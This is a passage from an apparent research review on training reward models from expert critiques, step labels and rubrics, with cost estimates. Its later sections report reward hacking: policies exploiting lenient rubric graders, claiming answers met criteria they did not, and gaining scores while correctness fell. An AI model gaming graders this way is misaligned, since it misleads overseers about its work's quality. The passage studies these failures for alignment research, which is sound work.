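Newer methods bring written feedback into reinforcement learning. According to Li and colleagues, Critique-GRPO trains a policy on both its first attempts and the revisions it makes after a critique, while MulFeRL gives written feedback only on failed attempts and rewards progress that a verifier confirms. These methods mainly suit problems with checkable answers. No program can confirm that a revised research report is better, so an expert would have to read it again. The policy also keeps producing attempts that need new comments, faster than experts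 can write them if each report takes an hour. A reward model trained on earlier critiques can assess new reports without an expert's help.

### Expert hours and critiques of long reports

Both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH count critiques rather than the hours spent writing them. For long reports, writing critiques takes a small part of the expert's time. If an expert needs two hours to read two reports and 10 minutes to write about each, critiques add about 17% to the reading time. In EnGRICH's comparison, only a fifth of the pairs had critiques, which would add just over 3%. If the same 3-point gain carried over to research reports, critiques would be a very good use of the extra time.

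Experts who have already read both reports should critique every pair, since writing the critique adds relatively little time. Critiques are scarce in existing datasets because most annotators weren't asked for any. MetaRM and EnGRICH's rubric generator would still be useful because they let a developer train on additional pairs that have cheaper preference labels and no expert critique.

Total reading time is a bigger obstacle. Even the 3,000 critiqued pairs in EnGRICH's smallest test with human critiques would take 6,000 hours to read, or about three years of full-time work for one expert. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had at least three people judge each pair, which would triple the time. Nobody knows whether a few hundred detailed critiques could replace several thousand short ones. They might, because an expert can make many more points about a 20-page report than about a 280-word answer.

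Matching critiques would also be harder. If an expert writes that a classifier "may just be detecting the topic" and the reward model writes that the experiment "lacks matched prompts", the language model comparing them has to recognize that these can be the same objection. GPT-5 mini's 86% accuracy was measured on comments about chat answers, and the model might do worse on technical criticism.

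A single expert will also overlook more faults in a long report. Under RM-NLHF, a reward model loses precision for reporting a real fault the expert missed, just as it would for reporting a false one. Pooling critiques from several experts would reduce this problem, but each additional expert would have to read the whole report.

Experts can make the matching easier by writing each reason as a separate point that cites specific evidence. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* recommends this format and argues that annotators would only have to organize what they would write anyway. If experts also ranked the points by importance, a reward model could learn which faults decided the verdict without a language model having to infer them from a paragraph of prose.

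## Reward models trained on labels for each step

Step labels cover the sound steps as well as the faulty ones, so a reward model learns what the expert checked and accepted, whereas a critique covers only the faults the expert chose to mention. Nearly all the evidence on step labels comes from mathematics. Mathematical solutions, unlike research reports, have fairly clear steps and a final answer that a program can often check.

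### What a step label adds to a verdict

In a math solution, a step is usually a line or short paragraph that makes one calculation or deduction. Its label records whether the step is correct given everything before it. To compare whole solutions, developers often multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Report C had eleven steps that scored 0.95 and one that scored 0.10, so the product was 0.06, while the average was 0.88. Multiplying also penalizes length, even when no single step looks suspicious. Twelve steps at 0.95 come to 0.54, and thirty come to 0.21.

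On hard problems, the location of the first error in a solution gives a reward model much more information than a verdict of right or wrong. Suppose 95% of a model's twelve-step solutions to a problem are wrong. A verdict on one solution then provides only 0.29 bits on average, because it is almost always "wrong". If the first error is equally likely to be in any of the twelve steps, its location adds 3.4 bits on average. With verdicts alone, the reward model can learn which steps caused the failures only by comparing many solutions.

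Labels for steps after the first error are harder to interpret. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. The later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong number, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether they are correct. The benchmark, a set of 3,400 solutions for testing step checkers, therefore records only the earliest error.

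### The two founding experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first comprehensive comparison of step labels and final-answer labels, using grade school math problems. Annotators saw a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions for training one reward model. A second reward model learned only from whether solutions reached the right answer, which a program could check for 96 solutions per problem.

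A model trained on human-written solutions then produced 96 solutions to each test problem, and each of three methods selected one. The last column of the table shows how often a solution with the right final answer contained a wrong step.

| Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
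| Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Step labels seem to have added little. The differences between the two reward models are small enough to be due to chance, and the model trained on step labels started from the other's parameters, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to math, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. In research, a flawed experiment can easily produce the expected conclusion.

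Even in math, rewarding a policy directly for right answers left many reasoning errors. One such policy wrote "there are 2 days in a day" while solving a problem about face masks, and still got the right number. Wrong steps appeared in 12.4% of its right answers, compared with 5.5% for a similar policy trained against a reward model.

The experiment also shows that errors are harder to find when the final answer is right. On the training problems, where the model's most common answer was wrong, two annotators agreed on the first error 92% of the time, after the team had removed the least consistent annotators. On solutions with right final answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning was correct, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.34. Research reports resemble the second group, because the expert has no wrong final answer to use as a sign that an error exists.

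In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a much larger experiment and released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human step labels on solutions to harder, competition-level problems. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their process reward model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 recent exam questions, mostly in science and math, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the model trained on final answers scored 63.8%.

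The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used their large process reward model instead of human labelers to label the same solutions in several ways. Small reward models trained on step labels beat those trained on one verdict per solution at every dataset size, even when the verdicts came from the large reward model, which could reject a right answer with bad reasoning. Those verdicts are more like an expert's verdict on a report than final-answer checks are. A few step labels did about as well as many final-answer labels, which fits the earlier result from DeepMind.

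The human labelers marked steps only up to the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues point out that when there is no answer to check, this takes about as much work as judging the whole solution right or wrong, since the labeler has to find a mistake to know that the solution is wrong. This may be the most useful point in either experiment for saving expert time, because the expert can record where the error is with almost no extra work.

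Lightman and colleagues also found that the choice of solutions to label matters. They used a small reward model to score 1,000 solutions per problem and selected the highest-scoring ones, reserving 80% of the selection for solutions with wrong answers. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution, though the labels again came from the large reward model. No program can pick out the research reports that are convincing but wrong. A developer could still send experts the reports that the current reward model scores highest, since finding a serious flaw in one of those should improve the model the most.

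### Automatic step labels

Human labels are expensive, so many developers now generate step labels automatically. In the most common method, Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues the solution several times from a given step and a program checks the final answers. If any of eight continuations reaches the right answer, the step counts as correct.

These labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. If it can finish a hard problem from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the method then marks the correct step as wrong. If the model also has a 10% chance per attempt of repairing a wrong step, the method marks that step as correct 57% of the time. It marks correct steps as correct at the same rate, so the label carries no information. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that wrong steps are marked as correct more often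 when the model corrects itself.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on labels from three sources. The first score in the table measures how well the models find the earliest error in a solution, balancing accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. The second is how often the models choose a solution with the right answer from a set of eight.

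| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but came last on best of eight, where none of the three beat a majority vote's 66.2%. The order reverses because best of eight tests only the final answer, and models often reach right answers through flawed steps. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade school problems and in 51.8% on their hardest set. A reward model that correctly rejects such solutions gets no credit on best of eight. For research reports, the relevant measure is how well a reward model finds errors.

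Automatic labels have improved since then. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 40% of the data on which Monte Carlo estimation and a language model agreed about where the error was. Training on this subset worked about as well as training on the language model's labels for the full set. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports a method that finds errors more accurately than Monte Carlo estimation by favoring steps that move a model toward the known answer. But human labels still seem valuable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that step annotations are still particularly important for locating errors and that a reward model trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly.

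Monte Carlo estimation would be almost useless for research reports. *Beyond the First Error* used 23,040 GPU hours to label about a million math steps with eight continuations each, or about 83 GPU seconds per step. Continuing a research project eight times from its choice of data would require running the later experiments eight times, with no known answer to check the results against.

### Step checkers that write out their reasoning

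A generative step checker writes an assessment of each step before labeling it. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained such checkers on about 1% of PRM800K. They had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write assessments of solutions from the dataset, and kept only those whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 assessments, which covered about 8,000 labels, and then trained other models to write similar assessments.

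The resulting checker, ThinkPRM, was up to 8 points better at finding the first error than classifiers trained on about a hundred times as many labels. It also did better outside math, by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming. The human labels served as an answer key for selecting good assessments, while the reasoning model supplied the knowledge of how to check a step. The method discarded solutions that the model couldn't judge correctly, so 1,000 successful assessments may have required more than 8,000 human labels. It may also teach little about errors that the model never catches.

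Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether a verdict on the whole solution would have been enough. Selecting assessments by the final verdict left 128,000 to train on, compared with 65,000 when every step label had to match. The smaller set produced a substantially better checker, so step labels helped even though the model could already reason about the problems.

ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and once it marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. Other checkers have the opposite problem of accepting bad steps, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to reduce. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests whether checkers stay accurate when someone changes a solution in ways that don't affect its correctness. A policy in training could learn to exploit any sensitivity to these changes.

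Checkers also get worse as the work gets harder. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had math experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, mostly proofs and other open-ended questions. A leading process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5, the best of the 29 models tested, scored 69.7.

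The labeling, including three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, even ThinkPRM's 8,000 labels would take more than 2,100 hours. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes generative step checkers trained without ground-truth answers, which would suit research better, but it tests them on math.

### What counts as a step in research

A step in a research report can be a factual claim, a design choice, an experiment or an inference from results, and each needs a different check. For a claim that earlier lie detectors failed on long answers, the expert checks the source. For an experiment, they may need the code and logs. An inference can be wrong even if every number behind it is right. A design choice, such as which layer's activations to use, is rarely right or wrong, so the expert has to judge whether it was reasonable and whether it threatens the conclusion.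 *PRO-Step* (2026) makes a related point about answering questions from retrieved documents, where each step needs both valid logic and support in the documents.

Someone also has to decide where each step begins and ends. Zheng and colleagues found that some math solutions were broken into many tiny steps and others into a few long paragraphs, so they had a language model divide them again without changing the content. A model could also split research reports into steps, but it would need to record which steps depend on which, because a report may contain several experiments where a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, while the steps of a proof usually form a single sequence.

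The work of AI agents that search the web and use software is somewhat closer to research. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has 8,509 step labels on 1,000 agent runs, a quarter of them from GAIA, a set of tasks that require looking up and combining information. Experts marked each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. The neutral label covered reasonable exploration that made no progress, such as opening a valid link to a page that no longer existed. If a step was wrong, every later step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

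Two experts agreed on 89.1% of the labels, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. That is surprisingly high for such varied work, but both experts could see official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have pushed them toward the same answer. The final human labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, so the experts didn't simply copy the models.

Other papers suggest that the reliability of step labels depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 on whether computer-use agents' actions were consistent with their task. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), annotators found redundant actions much harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026)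 reports that an automated verifier agreed with people less often about an agent's process than about its outcome, because judging the process is more subjective.

Fan and colleagues also found that the weakest of their five models had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes. A reward model for research that averaged step scores might likewise favor a short, unambitious report. Combining step scores with a judgment of the whole would help. In Fan and colleagues' tests, step and outcome scores together selected better runs than outcome scores alone.

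There is less information about how long labeling takes. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators took about 20 minutes to review the errors that a model had flagged in a customer-service or similar tool-use run, and 30 minutes for a data-analysis run. Labeling every step without that help would presumably take longer. Annotators still have to read a run to give a single verdict on it. For *OSReward* (2026), which collected one verdict per run, they read every screenshot, thought and action, and the project took roughly 800 hours.

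### One report with ten claims

Suppose report C makes ten claims, and each takes 6 minutes to read and 5 minutes to check. The fourth claim, that no test prompts appear in the training data, is false. The fifth, seventh and tenth claims are about the classifier's accuracy and depend on the fourth. The eighth claim, that the model lies more often when a prompt offers it a reward, does not depend on the fourth and is true.

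An expert who only has to say whether report C is sound can stop after the fourth claim, at 44 minutes, but the resulting label doesn't show what is wrong. Labeling each claim up to the first serious flaw also takes 44 minutes, and shows that the first three claims held up and the fourth failed. Labeling all ten claims takes 110 minutes, and also shows that three later claims fail because the fourth does and that the eighth holds up.

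For a rough average over many reports, assume that each claim has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, regardless of the others.

| What the expert records | Report C | Average time | Average information | Bits an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or unsound | 44 minutes | 72 minutes | 0.9 bits | 0.8 |
| First serious flaw | 44 minutes | 72 minutes | 3.1 bits | 2.6 |
| All ten claims | 110 minutes | 110 minutes | 4.7 bits | 2.6 |

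Naming the first flaw gives more than three times as much information per hour as a plain verdict, because the expert does the same work for both. Labeling every claim gives the same rate as stopping at the first flaw, since each additional claim takes 11 minutes and yields about half a bit either way.

Claims in real reports depend on each other, which favors stopping at the first failed claim. Once the fourth claim has failed, the labels on the three that rest on it are predictable, so the expert would provide more information by starting another report. But a reward model trained this way would get few labels on the later parts of flawed reports, and might judge conclusions poorly. It would also get no label showing that the eighth claim was worth keeping.

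The calculation changes if the expert also has to rank report C against others, because that requires reading the rest of it. Finishing the report brings the total to 80 minutes, and checking the last six claims adds 30 more. The expert could save 15 of those 30 minutes by skipping the three claims that obviously fail because the fourth does. Ranking and step labels therefore combine well, since the expert can use the same reading for both.

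### Objections to labeling research steps

Research steps can be hard to check one at a time. Even in math, Zheng and colleagues had to discard about 30% of solutions because fewer than three out of five experts with doctoral-level training agreed on the first error, although they had reference solutions. A research claim may also depend on data that the expert hasn't seen, so experts need the code and logs, and a way to mark a step as unconfirmed. The difficulty also varies by label. Scientists agreed far more often on whether a reviewer's criticism was correct than on whether it was significant. Step labels should therefore record whether a claim holds, and leave its importance to a separate judgment of the whole report.

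A step may also look sound until later results undermine it. Report C might give good reasons for choosing a layer, and then show in its last experiment that this layer carries no information about lying. *GPRM* (2026) describes a step checker that reads the later steps before judging each one. It checks whether the later steps use the step reasonably, whether the step still helps solve the problem, and whether it is correct in itself. This is awkward to use while a model is still working, because someone has to complete the work first, but a finished report already contains the later steps.

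In hindsight, however, experts may mark a good step as wrong because it led nowhere. A well-designed experiment that finds nothing was still a good step, and marking it as wrong would teach a policy to avoid risky questions. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to the right answer. For research, experts could record separately whether a step was reasonable when the researcher took it and whether it turned out to be right. The second label requires reading to the end, so an expert who stops at the first flaw can't always give it.

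The most difficult objection is that experts may reward steps because they are familiar. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that step-level feedback selects for reasoning that people understand. One of their examples is computer chip layout. A program can optimize a layout for power use and area without anyone understanding why it works, while judging each design decision would take detailed expertise. Experts could similarly favor a conventional method over an unusual one that would have worked. The neutral label helps a little, since experts can use it for an unfamiliar step that isn't wrong. But Fan and colleagues found that language models struggle to tell neutral steps from harmful ones, so a trained reward model may penalize exploration even if the experts didn't.

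Uesato and colleagues recommend judging outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and judging steps otherwise. If a new lie detector works on a large hidden test set, it doesn't matter much that its design looked odd. Many alignment questions have no such test, for example whether a training method would still work on a much more capable model. The expert then has to rely mostly on the steps, and can't check a method without being able to follow it.

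## Rubrics written by experts and applied by a model

In all the formats so far, an expert reads every output that is judged. With a rubric, the expert can instead write the criteria once and have a language model check each output against them. The weighted total serves as the reward, an approach researchers call rubrics as rewards.

### How reuse lowers the cost

Suppose an expert takes 40 hours to write a rubric, or one hour to grade a report directly. If a model grades 1,000 reports with the rubric, the rubric takes 2.4 minutes of expert time per report. It saves expert time from the 41st report onwards, provided it stays valid. But the policy changes during training, so criteria that separated good reports from bad ones at the start may stop doing so.

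This comparison is too favorable to rubrics, because a reward model trained on expert comparisons can also score 1,000 reports without further expert time. It is fairer to compare what experts can produce in 40 hours, which is either one rubric or about 19 comparisons of reports that each take an hour to read. The comparisons can cover 19 research questions, but the rubric covers only one. A criterion about matching honest and deceptive prompts by topic doesn't help score a report on another alignment problem. Writing rubrics for 100 questions would take 4,000 hours. If the policy writes only ten reports on each question, that is four hours per report, which is longer than an expert would need to read each one.

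Training a policy that does well on new questions takes many rubrics. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on 1,864 science and math problems, each with its own expert-written rubric. At 40 hours each, writing that many rubrics would take one expert about 37 years of full-time work.

### What expert-written rubrics cost

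The most detailed rubrics come from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree whose top item is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The writers split items into smaller ones until an expert could check each of the smallest in under 15 minutes. A model marks these lowest-level items as passed or failed, and the score for each higher item is the weighted average of the items below it. The rubrics have 8,316 lowest-level items, from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

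Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it, often over several rounds. This took many tens of hours per paper on average. The team had to contact 42 authors to find 20 who would help, and found it hard to train others to write equally good rubrics. Grading one replication by hand also took tens of hours, so the team built an automated grader. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 against experts' grades and cost about $66 per replication, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert.

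For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to write 80 tasks that each call for a multi-page report. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, including time to write the task and its 15 to 60 criteria and to score three AI-written answers. That comes to 800 to 1,600 hours for all 80 tasks. Reviewers sent back 41% of the criteria for improvement at some stage, so a first draft by one expert is probably not good enough to train on.

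HealthBench has far more tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that physicians wrote individual rubrics for its 5,000 medical conversations. At ProfBench's rate, writing them would have taken 50,000 to 100,000 hours, so physicians presumably spent much less time on each rubric. A reply in a medical chat also needs fewer checks than a long report.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human work on 101 questions that call for research reports, with 2,593 grading criteria. That is about 28 hours per question, or just over an hour per criterion, though the total may include time spent grading reports. One person drafted each rubric and revised it with a second person, and a third reviewed the result. These contributors had strong technical backgrounds but weren't specialists in each topic, so rubrics for alignment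 research could take longer.

| Rubric set | Work graded | Tasks | Criteria | Expert time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PaperBench* | Replications of papers | 20 | 8,316 | Many tens of hours |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Research reports | 101 | 2,593 | About 28 hours, all work included |
| *ProfBench* | Professional reports | 80 | About 2,450 | 10–20 hours, including scoring |

Spending this time seems to produce criteria that different people apply in the same way. When other experts rechecked some of ProfBench's answers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.91, compared with 0.20 for the instructors who graded student proposals. ProfBench's criteria are very specific. For example, one is whether a report states that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The proposal rubric had to fit every student's topic, so its criteria were more general.

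Having a language model elaborate on experts' criteria can make automated grades less accurate. When Sharma and colleagues had a model add qualifiers and examples to the criteria, the automated graders' F1 score against human grades fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, probably because the additions changed what the criteria meant. Short examples written by people raised the F1 score by one to three points.

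### Rubrics extracted from research papers

A cheaper option is to reuse existing expert writing. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 research questions whose rubrics come largely from survey papers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues applied the same idea to training, aiming to improve a model's research plans without paying experts to write rubrics or grade plans.

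A language model extracted a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference plan from each paper. A second model cut the list to ten criteria and picked the best of up to three such sets per paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences. One goal was to design a system that improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. Its criteria included that the system should determine automatically when to stop revising.

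The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the policy's plans using the criteria and reference plan, which made grading easier than planning. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying its choices and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans over 750 words. The grader was too lenient at first, so the team made it list a plan's weaknesses before scoring.

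To evaluate the final model, 25 machine learning experts compared its plans for 100 goals with the starting model's. Three experts judged each pair of plans and had 45 minutes per judgment, for a total of 225 hours.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. They found its plans sounder and more likely to succeed, but also more complicated, and preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the other plan twice. Experts who each preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time regardless of the goal would produce about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses by chance. The study therefore gives strong evidence that training helped on average, but little evidence about which individual plans were better.

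The same experts also checked the plans against the rubrics. The trained model's plans met 79.8% of the criteria and the starting model's met 73.8%, a difference of about half a criterion per plan. The 70% win rate comes from a similarly small gain in overall scores, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of ten, so both measures rose by about 6% of their scale. The experts tended to count a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all, which left less room for a difference between the models.

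Experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This suggests that a model can extract sensible criteria from papers, but the ratings don't show which criteria are missing.

When three leading models graded the plans together, their grades matched the experts' consensus only weakly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.297. Some of the mismatch must come from disagreement among the experts. These grades may be good enough to compare two models over hundreds of goals, but they are unreliable for a single plan.

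### Which parts of the training mattered

Goel and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time when training a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the results.

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Full method | 29.7% |
| Without filtering the extracted data | 28.8% |
| With a KL penalty | 23.3% |
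| Without the criteria for each goal | 20.9% |
| Without the general guidelines | 19.8% |

The seven general guidelines alone raised the score from 12.0% to 20.9%, half of the full method's gain. They apply to every goal, so an expert would have to write them only once. Criteria for individual goals accounted for the other half but would take experts much longer to write. Claude used both the criteria and the guidelines to grade, which favors a policy trained on both.

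Removing the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model helped, but training the larger model eventually went too far. The grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude, which was not used in training. The plans gained unnecessary detail, which may have misled the weaker grader. The grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude rated them as less so. The team therefore used the version from step 100, but the experts still rated its plans poorly on feasibility.

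A model trained only on medical research goals also improved by 15% on machine learning goals, as scored by automated graders. A policy can apparently learn general planning habits from rubrics that each cover one goal, but the grader still needs a new rubric for every new goal.

### Turning comparisons into criteria

Experts often notice what matters only when they see two reports side by side, so comparisons can produce new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues automated this during training with a method called OnlineRubrics. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria, which the grader uses alongside the human-written ones.

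OnlineRubrics can catch faults that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. For example, a rubric for a chemistry question may award full marks for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, even if the answer adds irrelevant details. Rezaei and colleagues also show mathematically why missing criteria matter. They assume that an answer's true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The error in the direction in which training pushes the policy is then at most

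$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_{\text{missing}}\rVert_1$$

where the first factor measures how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters θ, and the second is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a correct criterion lowers this limit, but the result doesn't cover criteria that are wrong.

In the OnlineRubrics experiments, the extra criteria raised scores on public benchmarks by up to about 8 points compared with human-written rubrics alone. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After a correction for answer length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. Human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on seven of nine measures, but several of those measures used human-written rubrics for scoring. A model made all the comparisons, so the experiments don't measure how much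 experts' comparisons would add.

The method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), first published as Auto-Rubric, starts from human preferences. For each pair of answers, a language model writes criteria that would explain the preference. The method then checks whether a judge using those criteria picks the preferred answer, and revises them if not. A second stage keeps a small, varied set of criteria by maximizing a determinant, much as Thekumparampil and colleagues did when choosing which outputs to rank. After 70 pairs of chat answers, new pairs added little, and the process ended with about 60 criteria grouped under five headings.

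An 8-billion-parameter judge using these criteria scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size and family trained on 26 million pairs. For hour-long reports, 70 comparisons would take about 146 hours, which a small group of experts could manage.

However, the judge had most of its ability without those 70 pairs. It scored 74.4% with no criteria and 78.9% with an existing hand-written prompt. Criteria derived from AI preferences also worked almost as well as those derived from human preferences. The pairs seem to have guided which parts of its existing knowledge the judge used. This approach may work for qualities such as clarity, but less well for a technical flaw that the judge can't recognize.

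Poor criteria can also make a judge less accurate. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) had models write their own rubrics for difficult pairs of answers. One judge was right 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a poor one. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the model that rated the rubrics had access to the correct answer. The paper then trained the judge to assess each rubric before using it and to ignore misleading ones, which raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%.

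More criteria don't necessarily help. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that randomly deleting a few criteria from an existing set of model-written rubrics lowered a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 points. Their own method makes a model cite evidence from both answers before it writes criteria, and needed only 3,000 pairs to train a rubric generator that a judge could use without further training.

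Comparisons can also set the weights. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), language models and human annotators listed the ways in which pairs of code suggestions differed. For each criterion i, a model recorded $s_i$ as 1 if the first suggestion was better, −1 if the second was, and 0 if they were equal. The team then fitted

$$P(\text{developer prefers the first})=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i s_i\Big)$$

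to developers' actual choices, so that $\beta_i$ estimates how much criterion i matters to them. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a rubric total as the score. Fitting it again to automated judges' choices revealed eight criteria that they weighted differently. In chats about code, for example, judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones. An expert could similarly write criteria for research reports and let comparisons determine the weights, without having to guess how many points a missing control should cost.

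Developers' written explanations reveal reasons that their choices alone don't. EnGRICH's gains suggest that a model can turn these explanations into criteria for judging new outputs.

### Audit and diagnosis

Experts can read a rubric and correct it, which they can't do with the parameters of a scalar reward model. If the policy starts writing bloated reports, an expert can look for the criterion that rewards the extra text and change it without collecting new judgments.

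Separate scores also help locate problems. Sharma and colleagues found that leading research agents usually met explicit requests, but that 45% to 50% of their failures involved unstated requirements or combining information from several sources. Goel and colleagues could see that specificity had stopped improving while other qualities continued to improve, which a single score would have hidden. These benefits depend on the grader applying each criterion correctly.

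### Lenient graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied what happens when the model applying a rubric makes mistakes. They trained policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader said a policy had newly met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

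Both graders made the same three kinds of mistake. Suppose a criterion requires report C to use separate test data and to explain how the researchers checked for overlap. A lenient grader might give credit for the separate data alone, infer a check that the report never states, or accept a general discussion of data quality. Each kind of mistake accounted for roughly a third of the wrongly given credits. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many of the mistakes in which a grader gives credit for meeting only one part.

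*OPD Before RL* (2026) also describes a policy that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when a requested derivation was missing. Late in training, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41% of cases, so the rubric score could not distinguish them. To measure how much such claims affected the scores, the team regraded the answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion and give no credit for claims alone. Developers could apply the same rule to the grader during training.

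For research reports, evidence outside the text is harder to fake. PaperBench reruns the agent's code on a fresh computer and checks the results, so an agent can't earn the points for results by typing in the expected numbers. Starace and colleagues still say they can't rule out loopholes.

### Qualities missing from the rubric

Even a perfect grader would miss some qualities that experts recognize, because experts can't write all of them into a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers could tell outputs apart by comparing them, but their rubric scores hardly separated the same outputs. Gaps in a rubric are more dangerous in training, where the policy can raise its score at the expense of whatever the rubric leaves out.

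Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the policy trained on medical questions using the better grader. Three leading models compared its answers with the starting model's. They preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

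The rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. The rubrics were mostly model-written, but physicians' criteria for HealthBench had a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on including things. No human experts judged the final answers, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

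The experts in Goel and colleagues' study, by contrast, preferred the trained model. Its training had a strict length limit, general guidelines against flaws and an early stopping point, any of which could explain the difference. Experts writing rubrics for research reports could include similar safeguards and penalize unsupported claims and unnecessary experiments.

### Keeping a rubric valid during training

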